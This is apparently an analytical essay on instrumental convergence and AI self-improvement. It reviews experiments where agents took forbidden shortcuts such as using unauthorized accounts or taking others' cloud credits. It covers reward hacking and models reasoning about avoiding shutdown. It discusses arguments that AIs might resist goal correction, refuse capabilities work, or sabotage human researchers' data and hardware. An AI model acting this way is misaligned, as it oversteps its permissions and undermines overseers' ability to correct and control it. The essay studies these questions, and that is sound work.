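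Defenders of convergence can accept this and start from the goals people give to AI systems. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that certain conditions must be met if a certain end is to be achieved. People impose ends on AI systems through design, training and use. When a system pursues such an end for a long time in a particular environment, some conditions become necessary for success, whatever its designers intended. An AI that spends ten years looking for a cancer treatment may well need better methods than it started with, while an AI that books a flight probably won't. In this version of the argument, Goal Pursuit depends on the task, as it does in the deadline model. Fourie acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence so far.

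Even when the goal is known, whether an upgrade helps depends on what counts as helping. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An upgrade might help compared with doing nothing but hinder compared with starting work at once, as in the deadline model.

An AI might also come to value improvement for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI that often succeeded in training by gathering information or computing power could make the same mistake and keep seeking them after they stopped being useful. Thorstad doubts this would happen on a dangerous scale, because such examples often involve very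 simple systems and broader training should make these errors rarer.

### Would an AI pursue improvement to a disastrous degree?

An AI that sought some improvement would not necessarily seek enough to threaten humanity. Thorstad argues that an AI would accept human disempowerment to achieve its goals only if it cared far too little about that harm or far too much about something else. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would have flawed goals but would not be a threat.

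Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder to defend for improvement than for power over people. When an AI corrects a false belief or finds a faster way to sort a list, nobody else loses anything. An agent can sometimes gain even power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza in his sense. But he expects power to be at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way. Agents can compete for chips and electricity in the same way, so the danger from an AI's pursuit of improvement would depend largely on what it needed from others and how it meant to get it.

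The danger would also depend on how much power the AI could gain. Tarsney finds that most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted to seek nearly absolute power, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. This fits Bostrom's view that improvement would be especially valuable to an AI that could become the first superintelligence. If many powerful agents kept each other in check, Tarsney thinks that we might be able to predict relatively little about an AI's behavior from instrumental convergence.

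### Do language models pursue a single goal?

Most of these arguments assume an agent that consistently maximizes something. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligent agents don't do this. People pursue different and even conflicting aims depending on the situation, and the paper argues that truly intelligent AI would need the same flexibility in an unpredictable world. This may be right about people, but a system can be very capable at a narrow job without that flexibility in its aims.

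Today's language models do not fit the picture of a single-minded maximizer well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model applies other values when a goal is badly stated, although its answers about an imaginary case may not predict its behavior in a real one. Models can also be poor at maximizing. In the exam experiments by Fan and colleagues, they largely ignored how many points each question was worth.

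Tarsney notes that language models are not very goal-directed on their own, but that people can build them into agents that plan, act and respond to feedback. To seek improvement, such an agent only needs to notice that more knowledge or computing power would help with its task and act on that, even if it is not a perfect maximizer.

### What models do when given an ordinary task

The closest evidence comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested whether AI agents would take useful shortcuts. The researchers gave seven office-style computing tasks to ten models from seven companies. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was usually forbidden. Each model did all eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

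Three of the shortcuts resemble steps an AI might take to become more capable:

- using an unauthorized account to get a training job onto graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline;
- taking cloud-computing credits from another team without approval;
- leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, with rates of about 17% each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks, including the cloud-credit task, produced 73 of these cases. The other four, including the GPU and hidden-note tasks, produced only 13 in 960 runs.

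The models took the shortcut more often when it was more useful. When it was allowed, they took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it was useless. Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate for forbidden shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. We would expect roughly this pattern from instrumental reasoning, but not from a fixed urge to acquire resources.

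However, the models were trying to finish their tasks. The training job belonged to the user, and the credits kept a team's services running. Neither would have made the AI more capable. The hidden notes were closer to self-improvement because they could help later sessions, but their purpose was to continue the same support work. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

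In a different experiment, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. The paper focused on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check, as in math and coding. Because this training pushes a model directly towards an objective, it seems a likely place for instrumental goals to emerge.

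Alparslan and colleagues gave 76 prompts to 16 versions of the model and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning, such as plans to avoid shutdown or copy itself. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. So more training towards an objective did not steadily produce more instrumental reasoning. The exact rates are doubtful because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the 46.1% peak. Self-improvement was not among the six kinds of behavior they tested.

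*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran for long periods without a task. Each settled into building projects, investigating its own methods, or philosophizing. The paper suggests that these patterns reflect the models' training data and design. An agent that studies itself might appear to be seeking improvement, but without a task it is hard to say what the improvement would be for.

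These experiments are weak evidence about self-improvement. None of them tested whether models with many different goals would take an optional opportunity to make themselves more capable during an ordinary task. They do show that some models will break a rule to get a resource they need for a task, and do so much more often when they have no other way to finish it.

### Models told to improve themselves

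Experiments in which people ask a model for improvement cannot show whether it would have started without being told to. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports on leading models that could edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The researchers told the models to improve the prompt but let them decide what counted as an improvement and when to stop. Such a test can show what a model treats as better and when it treats the prompt as good enough.

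*Hyperagents* (2026) is closer to a mixed case. It describes a system in which agents rewrite their own code to get better at tasks such as grading Olympiad-level math. Some of their changes improved the process of improvement itself, although nobody had explicitly asked for that. The agents had found a useful means to an assigned end, much as Omohundro's argument predicts. But that end was already improvement, and the researchers had given them the tools and opportunity to pursue it. An AI asked only to grade the math might never have changed its own code.

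## Could an AI have reason to refuse to improve itself?

Two of the goals on Bostrom's list can conflict. An AI has reason to improve its thinking, but it also has reason to keep its present final goals, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards them. If becoming smarter might change those goals, the AI has to weigh one reason against the other.

Writers on AI risk have usually expected that AIs would choose to improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. He first posted his argument in May 2023, and Lawfare, which covers law and national security, published a version in May 2024.

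### Why a successor might be a threat

Salib starts from the usual argument that AI could endanger people. Capability and goals are independent, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. Some instrumental goals, such as getting resources and avoiding shutdown, can bring an AI into conflict with whoever is in its way. And alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intended, is hard. None of these premises depends on the maker being human, so Salib argues that if they give people reason to fear a more capable AI, they give an AI the same reason to fear its own successor.

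In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a more powerful system and tells it to collect steel. The new system begins to take apart the computers its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to stop it.

Salib argues that even a successor with the same goal could still become a rival. Suppose each system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible itself. From the steel available, the original could make 1,000 paperclips and the successor 2,000. The successor does best by taking all the steel, which leaves the original making none. If each system's goal were instead to maximize the total number of paperclips in the world, this outcome would serve the original's goal better, because the steel would yield twice as many.

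Salib expects AIs to care mainly about their own output, because developers usually train a system by rewarding it for what it does. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little. But rewarding an AI for its own output does not determine what it ends up wanting. If nobody else made paperclips during training, "more paperclips" and "more paperclips made by me" would have earned the same rewards, and the AI could have learned either goal.

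The two systems could instead share a single objective function, the formula that scores a system during training, so that a paperclip made by either counted for both. Salib thinks this would fail too, because an AI may not come to want what the formula rewards. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, yet few people would agree to starve in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile. Likewise, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal into the right shape. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to care about that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original would see each one as a waste of metal it could have bent.

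The original AI also could not easily copy the goals it had actually learned. They would be somewhere among the system's billions of numbers, and the AI might be no better than people at finding them. Retraining itself would raise the same problem as building a separate machine, because the retrained version might have different goals.

### An economist's version

Gans had already reached a related conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), using an economic model in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and a paperclip AI starts at 0 but can spend resources to become stronger.

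Let F(y) be the resources of everyone weaker than y, and c(y) the resources needed to reach strength y. The AI chooses y to maximize F(y) − c(y). Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1, so that F(y) is 100y. If c(y) is 40y², each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses, so the AI takes all 100 units and has 60 left after spending 40. If c(y) is 100y², it stops at y = 0.5, having taken 50 units and spent 25.

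Gans then adds that the AI cannot make itself stronger directly and has to switch on a specialist AI whose goal is to accumulate power. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources as well, leaving nothing for paperclips. A paperclip AI that understood this would never switch the specialist on. In a 2017 Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Gans complained that the usual story assumes people cannot solve the control problem but the AI can.

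The paperclip AI would still switch on AIs that specialize in research, because they would have no power to take its resources. So Gans's AI pursues better technology, such as ways to make paperclips from new materials, and refuses only to create something stronger than itself.

Salib considers two of Gans's assumptions contestable: that an AI can gain power only by creating a separate specialist, and that it cannot align the specialist with its own goals. Gans acknowledges how much depends on them. If a single AI could become more powerful while committing itself to its original goal, taking everything could again be its best plan. The line between research and power is also less clear than the model requires. For example, a research AI that discovered a flaw in banking software would have found a way to take other people's money.

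### Which ability comes first?

Salib accepts that an AI could retrain itself and eventually learn how to align an improved version. What the AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the result. He works through all six possible orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of the danger to people |
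|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Holds back until it has solved both problems | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
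| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib's estimates are not entirely consistent. If an AI learns to align a successor before it learns to improve itself, it can start improving as soon as it knows how. Whether it saw the risk before or after solving alignment should make little difference, yet Salib rates the danger low in one case and high in the other.

Salib thinks that by far the most likely order is for an AI to recognize the risk of improving itself, then become able to do it, then learn to align the improved system. To recognize the risk, an AI only has to understand that a more capable system might have different goals. To improve itself, it must also be able to do advanced AI research. Alignment should be harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. People fit this pattern.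 Most can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. OpenAI's GPT-4 also fit the pattern when Salib wrote, since it could explain why one AI might fear another but did not seem very good at AI research.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Such AIs would understand the danger but find alignment about as hard as people do, so people would have a fair chance of solving it first. Discussing the paper on Lawfare's podcast, he cautiously said that the danger from recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if the ability to see the risk comes first.

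Salib finds some comfort even in the orderings where alignment comes early. If aligning an AI were easier than improving one, people should solve alignment soon, since they can already improve AI. But an AI that knows how to pass on its own goals is no more likely to share ours. It might also find alignment easier than we do, because it could test changes on copies of itself and delete any copies whose behavior it disliked, and because a simple goal such as making paperclips may be easier to pass on than everything people care about.

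The pause could also be short. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hypothetical case in which developers run 10,000 emulations of the best human researchers at ten times normal speed. Together they would do more than 8,000 person-years of work every month. If that much work can solve alignment, AIs of roughly human ability might solve it within months.

### Which agents would protect their goals?

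Salib's argument works only if an AI judges an upgrade by its current goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that some agents would not do this. The paper describes a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that would let it rewrite its utility function to give every outcome the highest possible score.

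Suppose the agent expects to win 6 of its next 10 games if it leaves itself alone. If it makes the change, it will win only 1, because it will no longer care which moves it plays. Three kinds of agent would value the change differently:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Score without the change | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
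| Ignorant | By its present goals, without realizing that the change will affect its play | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goals, foreseeing how it will play | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible plan, it will turn itself only into versions that do equally well by its original goal. At each step, it rejects any version that would do worse, because that version has a lower expected score. It can still accept harmless changes, such as faster code that leads to the same decisions.

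So only a realistic agent has Salib's reason not to improve itself. An ignorant agent does not see the risk, and a hedonistic one would welcome a new goal that was easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can give an agent the hedonistic incentive, because it builds agents to maximize whatever reward they receive at each step. But realistic agents would resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

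The theorem assumes an agent that knows what every change would do and, like Good's ideal agent, has nothing to gain from a better mind. Salib's AI could gain a great deal from an upgrade but cannot be sure what it would turn into, so the theorem does not show whether a realistic AI would refuse one.

### When the risk is worth taking

A simple calculation shows how much risk such an AI should accept. Suppose an upgrade would multiply its output by k, but there is a probability p that the upgraded version would want something else and produce nothing the present AI values. The upgrade is worth having if (1 − p)k is greater than 1, which means that

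p < 1 − 1/k

An agent that wanted only to maximize its expected output should accept up to a 50% risk of losing its goals for an upgrade that doubled its output, and up to a 90% risk for one that raised it tenfold. In the earlier deadline model, an agent with 36 months to work could produce 5.7 times as much by improving first, so it should go ahead even with an 82% chance of losing its goals.

Recognizing the risk is therefore not enough to make an AI refuse, which is a serious gap in Salib's argument. The pause he describes is more plausible for an AI with a modest goal. An AI that is already 95% sure of finishing its task, and could raise that to 99% with an upgrade, should refuse if the chance of the upgrade changing its goals is more than about 4%. An AI would also accept less risk if it expected a changed successor to work against its goals, as the casting machine would, rather than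 just be useless.

Whether an AI has reason to refuse also depends on whether it minds being replaced. An AI that cared about the total number of paperclips would have no reason to preserve itself once a better paperclip maker existed. Salib allows in a note that an AI might gladly make way for a successor that perfectly shared its priorities. AI companies usually do improve their models by replacing them. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, points out that models that help with capabilities research are creating the systems that will supersede them. He thinks they should refuse, partly because companies will try to give each new generation whatever goals suit the company. But the prospect of being replaced gives a model a reason to refuse only if it wants to survive or doubts that its successor will share its goals.

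Some improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. It could add memory, use a better search tool, or speed up its code without changing its decisions. Salib agrees that better hardware is fairly low-risk, although he thinks people might notice an AI building a chip factory. He also suggests that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. Making exact copies worries him more, since copies that each cared only about their own output would compete, and large groups often do things that none of their members want.

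These concerns seem minor for a modest increase in speed, or for a copy that does one job and then shuts down. Salib's argument is much stronger against retraining. An AI that shared his fears would have reason to make the safe improvements first and use its extra ability to work on alignment, which might make the riskier improvements safe.

### Rivals and joint restraint

An AI with rivals might not wait. Suppose an upgrade would raise its output by 10% but carry a 15% risk of changing its goals. With no rivals, the AI should refuse, because the upgrade would reduce its expected output toward its current goals to 93.5% of the present level. But if refusing carried a 30% chance that a less cautious rival would take everything, its expected output without the upgrade would be 70% of the present level. The AI should then accept the upgrade, provided it was enough to hold off the rival.

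Salib thinks AIs could avoid this kind of race more easily than people can. They might show one another their code to prove their intentions, and identical copies might be able to predict each other's choices. There would also be very few of them at first. He also suggests that AIs could stop people from improving AI by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their programs or damaging their hardware.

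Joint restraint works only if almost every capable AI takes part. If each AI had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did so would be about 60% for ten AIs and less than 1% for a hundred. Identical copies would not choose independently, because they would tend to make the same decision, so either all of them would hold back or all would go ahead.

### Progress since 2024

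AI progress has not leveled off since Salib published his prediction. His remark about GPT-4's weakness at AI research is out of date, now that AI agents write much of the code at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

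This does not refute Salib, because he was predicting what AIs would choose, and developers have made the decisions. He warned of one such case, in which people use AI tools that have no grasp of their own goals to build better AI. He called this a serious danger but left it out of his argument because he did not count it as self-improvement.

The evidence fits less well with Salib's claim that an AI that can see the risk will hold back. Models have been able to explain the risk since GPT-4, and they still help to build their successors when developers ask. Salib could reply that explaining an argument is different from having goals to protect. But then AIs may become able to see the risk in the relevant sense later than he expected, perhaps after they can improve AI. He rated that order, in which an AI improves first and pauses later, as more dangerous.

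Role-playing games provide a little evidence of refusal. A commenter on Manheim's essay recalls a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs declined to begin rapid self-improvement because they doubted they could control the resulting superintelligences. However, people often play the AIs in such exercises, so the result may show only how people expect an AI to reason.

A real AI that wanted to refuse might not be able to. Manheim concedes that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until they had a model that complied. Refusal would slow a takeoff only if developers respected it or could not train it away.

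## How much capability can better algorithms add?

Even an AI that wanted to avoid changing its own goals could safely speed up its code. It could do this without manufacturing new hardware, and it could copy the faster version to all its machines at once. How much capability it gained would depend on how it used the computation it saved.

### From saved computation to capability

Suppose an AI has 1,000 processors, each running one copy of it. In an hour, each copy has a 30% chance of solving a typical programming problem, so 1,000 copies working on different problems solve about 300. The AI then finds an algorithm that lets it do everything, including training, with a quarter of the computation.

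The AI could use the savings to think longer. Each copy could make four attempts at its problem in an hour. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, and the AI can test whether a program works, the chance of solving the problem rises to 76%, because there is a 24% chance that all four attempts fail. The gain would be smaller if a copy kept making the same mistake or couldn't tell which attempt was right.

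The AI could instead run 4,000 copies on 4,000 problems and solve about 1,200 of them in an hour, compared with about 760 if 1,000 copies thought for longer. So it should run more copies if it has plenty of problems, and think longer if it needs to solve a particular one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI copies as AK/c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available to run the AI, and c is the computing power one copy needs when A is 1. Multiplying A by four has the same effect as buying four times as many processors, so AK measures "effective compute". Their model also allows research to speed up less than in proportion to effort, for instance because copies duplicate one another's work. If the speed of research rose with the square root of effort, four times as many copies would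 only double that speed.

Finally, the AI could train a stronger successor. With the new algorithm, a training run achieves what previously took four times as much compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a fourfold gain equals about ten months of that growth. The successor might also solve problems that the original would never solve, however many attempts it made.

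The AI can't use the same saved compute three times, although it could split it, for example by running twice as many copies and letting each think for twice as long. Real discoveries are also usually narrower than this one. For example, a faster way to run a trained model may not reduce the compute needed for training.

### How fast costs are falling

One way to measure progress is to track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

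Better algorithms explain only part of this price drop, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. For example, if cheaper chips cut the cost by a third each year, all other factors combined would have to cut it about 8.7-fold a year to produce a 13-fold annual drop.

Estimates also depend on what people measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price per token (a word or fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes) may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year for a given level of performance. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. The two measures can differ because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them to reach an answer.

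The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that progress from algorithms alone is very fast. A commenter replies that a 16- to 26-fold annual fall is a reasonable or slightly high estimate for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, but too high for algorithms alone, and that 3-fold is too low. Studies of a model's initial training leave out later training and distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. The rate for algorithms alone could therefore range from a little over 3-fold to perhaps 20-fold a year.

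### Cheaper answers and a higher ceiling

These figures measure how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, not how quickly the best systems improve. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rise for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Reasoning was an algorithmic advance, but it made each answer more expensive. The cost of running the most capable models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*, even as the price of any fixed level of ability falls.

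Better algorithms explain only part of the higher ceiling, since developers were also using far more compute. The two effects are hard to separate because an algorithm's value can depend on the size of the model. Whitfill and Wu say that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might work badly for the much larger GPT-4.

Other algorithms become more valuable with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, but 6,930-fold when they included gains that grow with scale. Most of that came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. So an AI limited to a small computer would have missed most of the measured progress.

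Distillation depends on scale too, because someone must train a large model before a small one can learn from it. An AI that is trying to surpass every existing system has no stronger model to learn from.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to find better algorithms. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts to improve and writes a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Language models then suggest edits, and the system runs and scores each new program. The system stores promising programs in a database and draws examples from it for the next round. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones.

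AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. On more than 50 open math problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own systems. According to Google Cloud, a better way of scheduling jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. That part must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

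AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it was helping to train its own successors, and Novikov and colleagues found that it works better with stronger models. But shortening a training run by 1% does little to make a model stronger. AlphaEvolve could revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, but its main results were solutions to particular problems, which did not make it better at solving new ones. It also needs an automatic way to score its ideas, so it cannot work on problems that require manual experiments.

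### Agents that rewrite their own code

By 2026, researchers were using similar methods to improve AI agents themselves. An agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the ordinary code that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what it does next. Rewriting the harness is much cheaper than training a new model.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that does this with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs for a range of AI research tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps the new version only if its solutions score higher on data that the inner agent never sees. Both language models stay the same throughout, so any gain must come from the harness.

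Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring program. The final version chooses among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best program. It also reads a summary of its earlier work instead of the whole record, so its prompts were 7 to 50 times shorter on most tests.

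The gains carried over to new tasks. On four sets of tests that were not used to choose the rewrites, the final agent did at least as well as the one Weco's engineers had built. One set involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. The agent also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On a separate group of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%.

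Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. They put a version from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the agent Weco's engineers built. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the other. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other, but there were too few runs to establish a difference, and more would have cost too much.

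AIDE² has to test every new version on its tasks, but ELITE, a system for coding agents, does not. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, had an agent propose seven changes to its own code and write a separate program for each. After automatic checks that the programs run, the agent reads them and combines the ideas it judges would work well together into a new version of itself. It then repeats the process, without ever measuring how many coding tasks any version can solve.

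Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that do test their candidates, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
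| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The other two systems chose their changes using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks shown in the table, and they gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. They had probably found tricks that suited those 60 tasks. ELITE did slightly worse on those tasks, but more of its improvement carried over to the other benchmarks. It also raised the SWE-bench Pro score of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3%.

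Most of the gain came early. In one run with DeepSeek, the first new version raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only 5 points. Ren and colleagues measured how well the agent solved coding tasks, so their results don't show whether it also got better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, finds that no study has established a way to turn progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

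### A model that edits its own weights

A new harness leaves the language model itself unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model change its weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, could read its weights, examine its internal activity as it worked on math problems, and write code to change the weights, but the researchers blocked ordinary training. In the sessions that produced the largest gains, they tested the model's chosen edit once on problems the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit.

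In the first eight of these sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and the model then finished more of its answers. The gain probably came more from finishing answers than from any new mathematical skill.

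Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model also repaired a damaged copy of itself that could not solve any of the math problems. It tested the repair only on math, but the repaired copy also regained 83% of the original model's accuracy on image tasks. This is weaker evidence that improvements to an undamaged model would carry over to such different tasks, because a repair only has to restore abilities the model already had.

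Fan, He and colleagues began every session with the original weights, so they did not find out whether an edited model was better at editing. They left further rounds to future work.

### The cost of checking

Testing whether a change helps can use more tokens than making it. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted the tokens that agents used to improve themselves while working through 105 coding tasks and 89 tasks at a computer terminal. For three elaborate methods, checking took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement. On one series of tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves.

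A much simpler method matched or beat the three elaborate methods on accuracy while using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Every four tasks, the agent looked at its recent failures and revised a short set of notes, which it did not test. Compared with an agent that never updated anything, it was 4.7 percentage points more accurate and used 3.6% more tokens.

Checking looks especially token-intensive here because the agents had so few tasks on which to use their improvements. One method, Meta-Harness, used 578 million tokens on improvement over 89 tasks, or 6.5 million per task. Over a million tasks, the same total would have been fewer than 600 tokens per task. As in the earlier deadline model, an agent has more reason to improve when it has more work ahead.

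An agent still needs some checks. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's basic checks that each program worked, its average score on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

### A proven limit

Mathematics sometimes limits how much a better algorithm can save. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its component frequencies. For a signal of n numbers, the obvious method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about n log n.

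In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). On November 24, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) steps are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard linear-circuit model, where each step multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, December 2026) reports that the result has a machine-checked proof.

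For a signal of about a million numbers (n = 2²⁰), ignoring constant factors, the obvious method takes about 1.1 trillion steps, the fast Fourier transform 21 million, and the new method 4.7 million. The fast Fourier transform made the calculation about 52,000 times faster, and the new method makes it only about 4.5 times faster again (the square root of 20). That gain could disappear in practice if the new method's constant factor were five times that of the fast Fourier transform. Longer signals help very little, since a tenfold gain would require a signal of about 10³⁰ numbers.

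Because the lower bound matches the new method, even a superintelligent AI could not improve on it by more than a constant factor within this model of computation. The AI might still save more computation by accepting an approximate answer, exploiting a pattern in a particular signal, or finding a way to do its task without a Fourier transform. The bound also applies to only one of the many calculations an AI performs. Nobody has proved a comparable lower bound on the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

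## How much capability can better hardware add?

An AI can also get more computation from hardware by using better chips, running on more of them, or using the ones it has more efficiently. The last is the quickest because it needs only new software.

Chips often sit idle waiting for data. If an AI's chips did useful calculations 40% of the time, keeping them fully busy would raise its output 2.5-fold, the most that eliminating idle time could achieve.

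Language models can already write some of the software that runs on AI chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip, designed to run language models. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the chip than code by human experts. If those parts took up half the running time, even the larger speedup would make the whole model only about 1.3 times faster.

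### Speed, copies and size

Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, but each copy still thinks at the same speed. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days. For 20 of those days, each step depends on the one before, so the copies can't divide the work. They can split the other 80 days evenly. With N copies, the project takes

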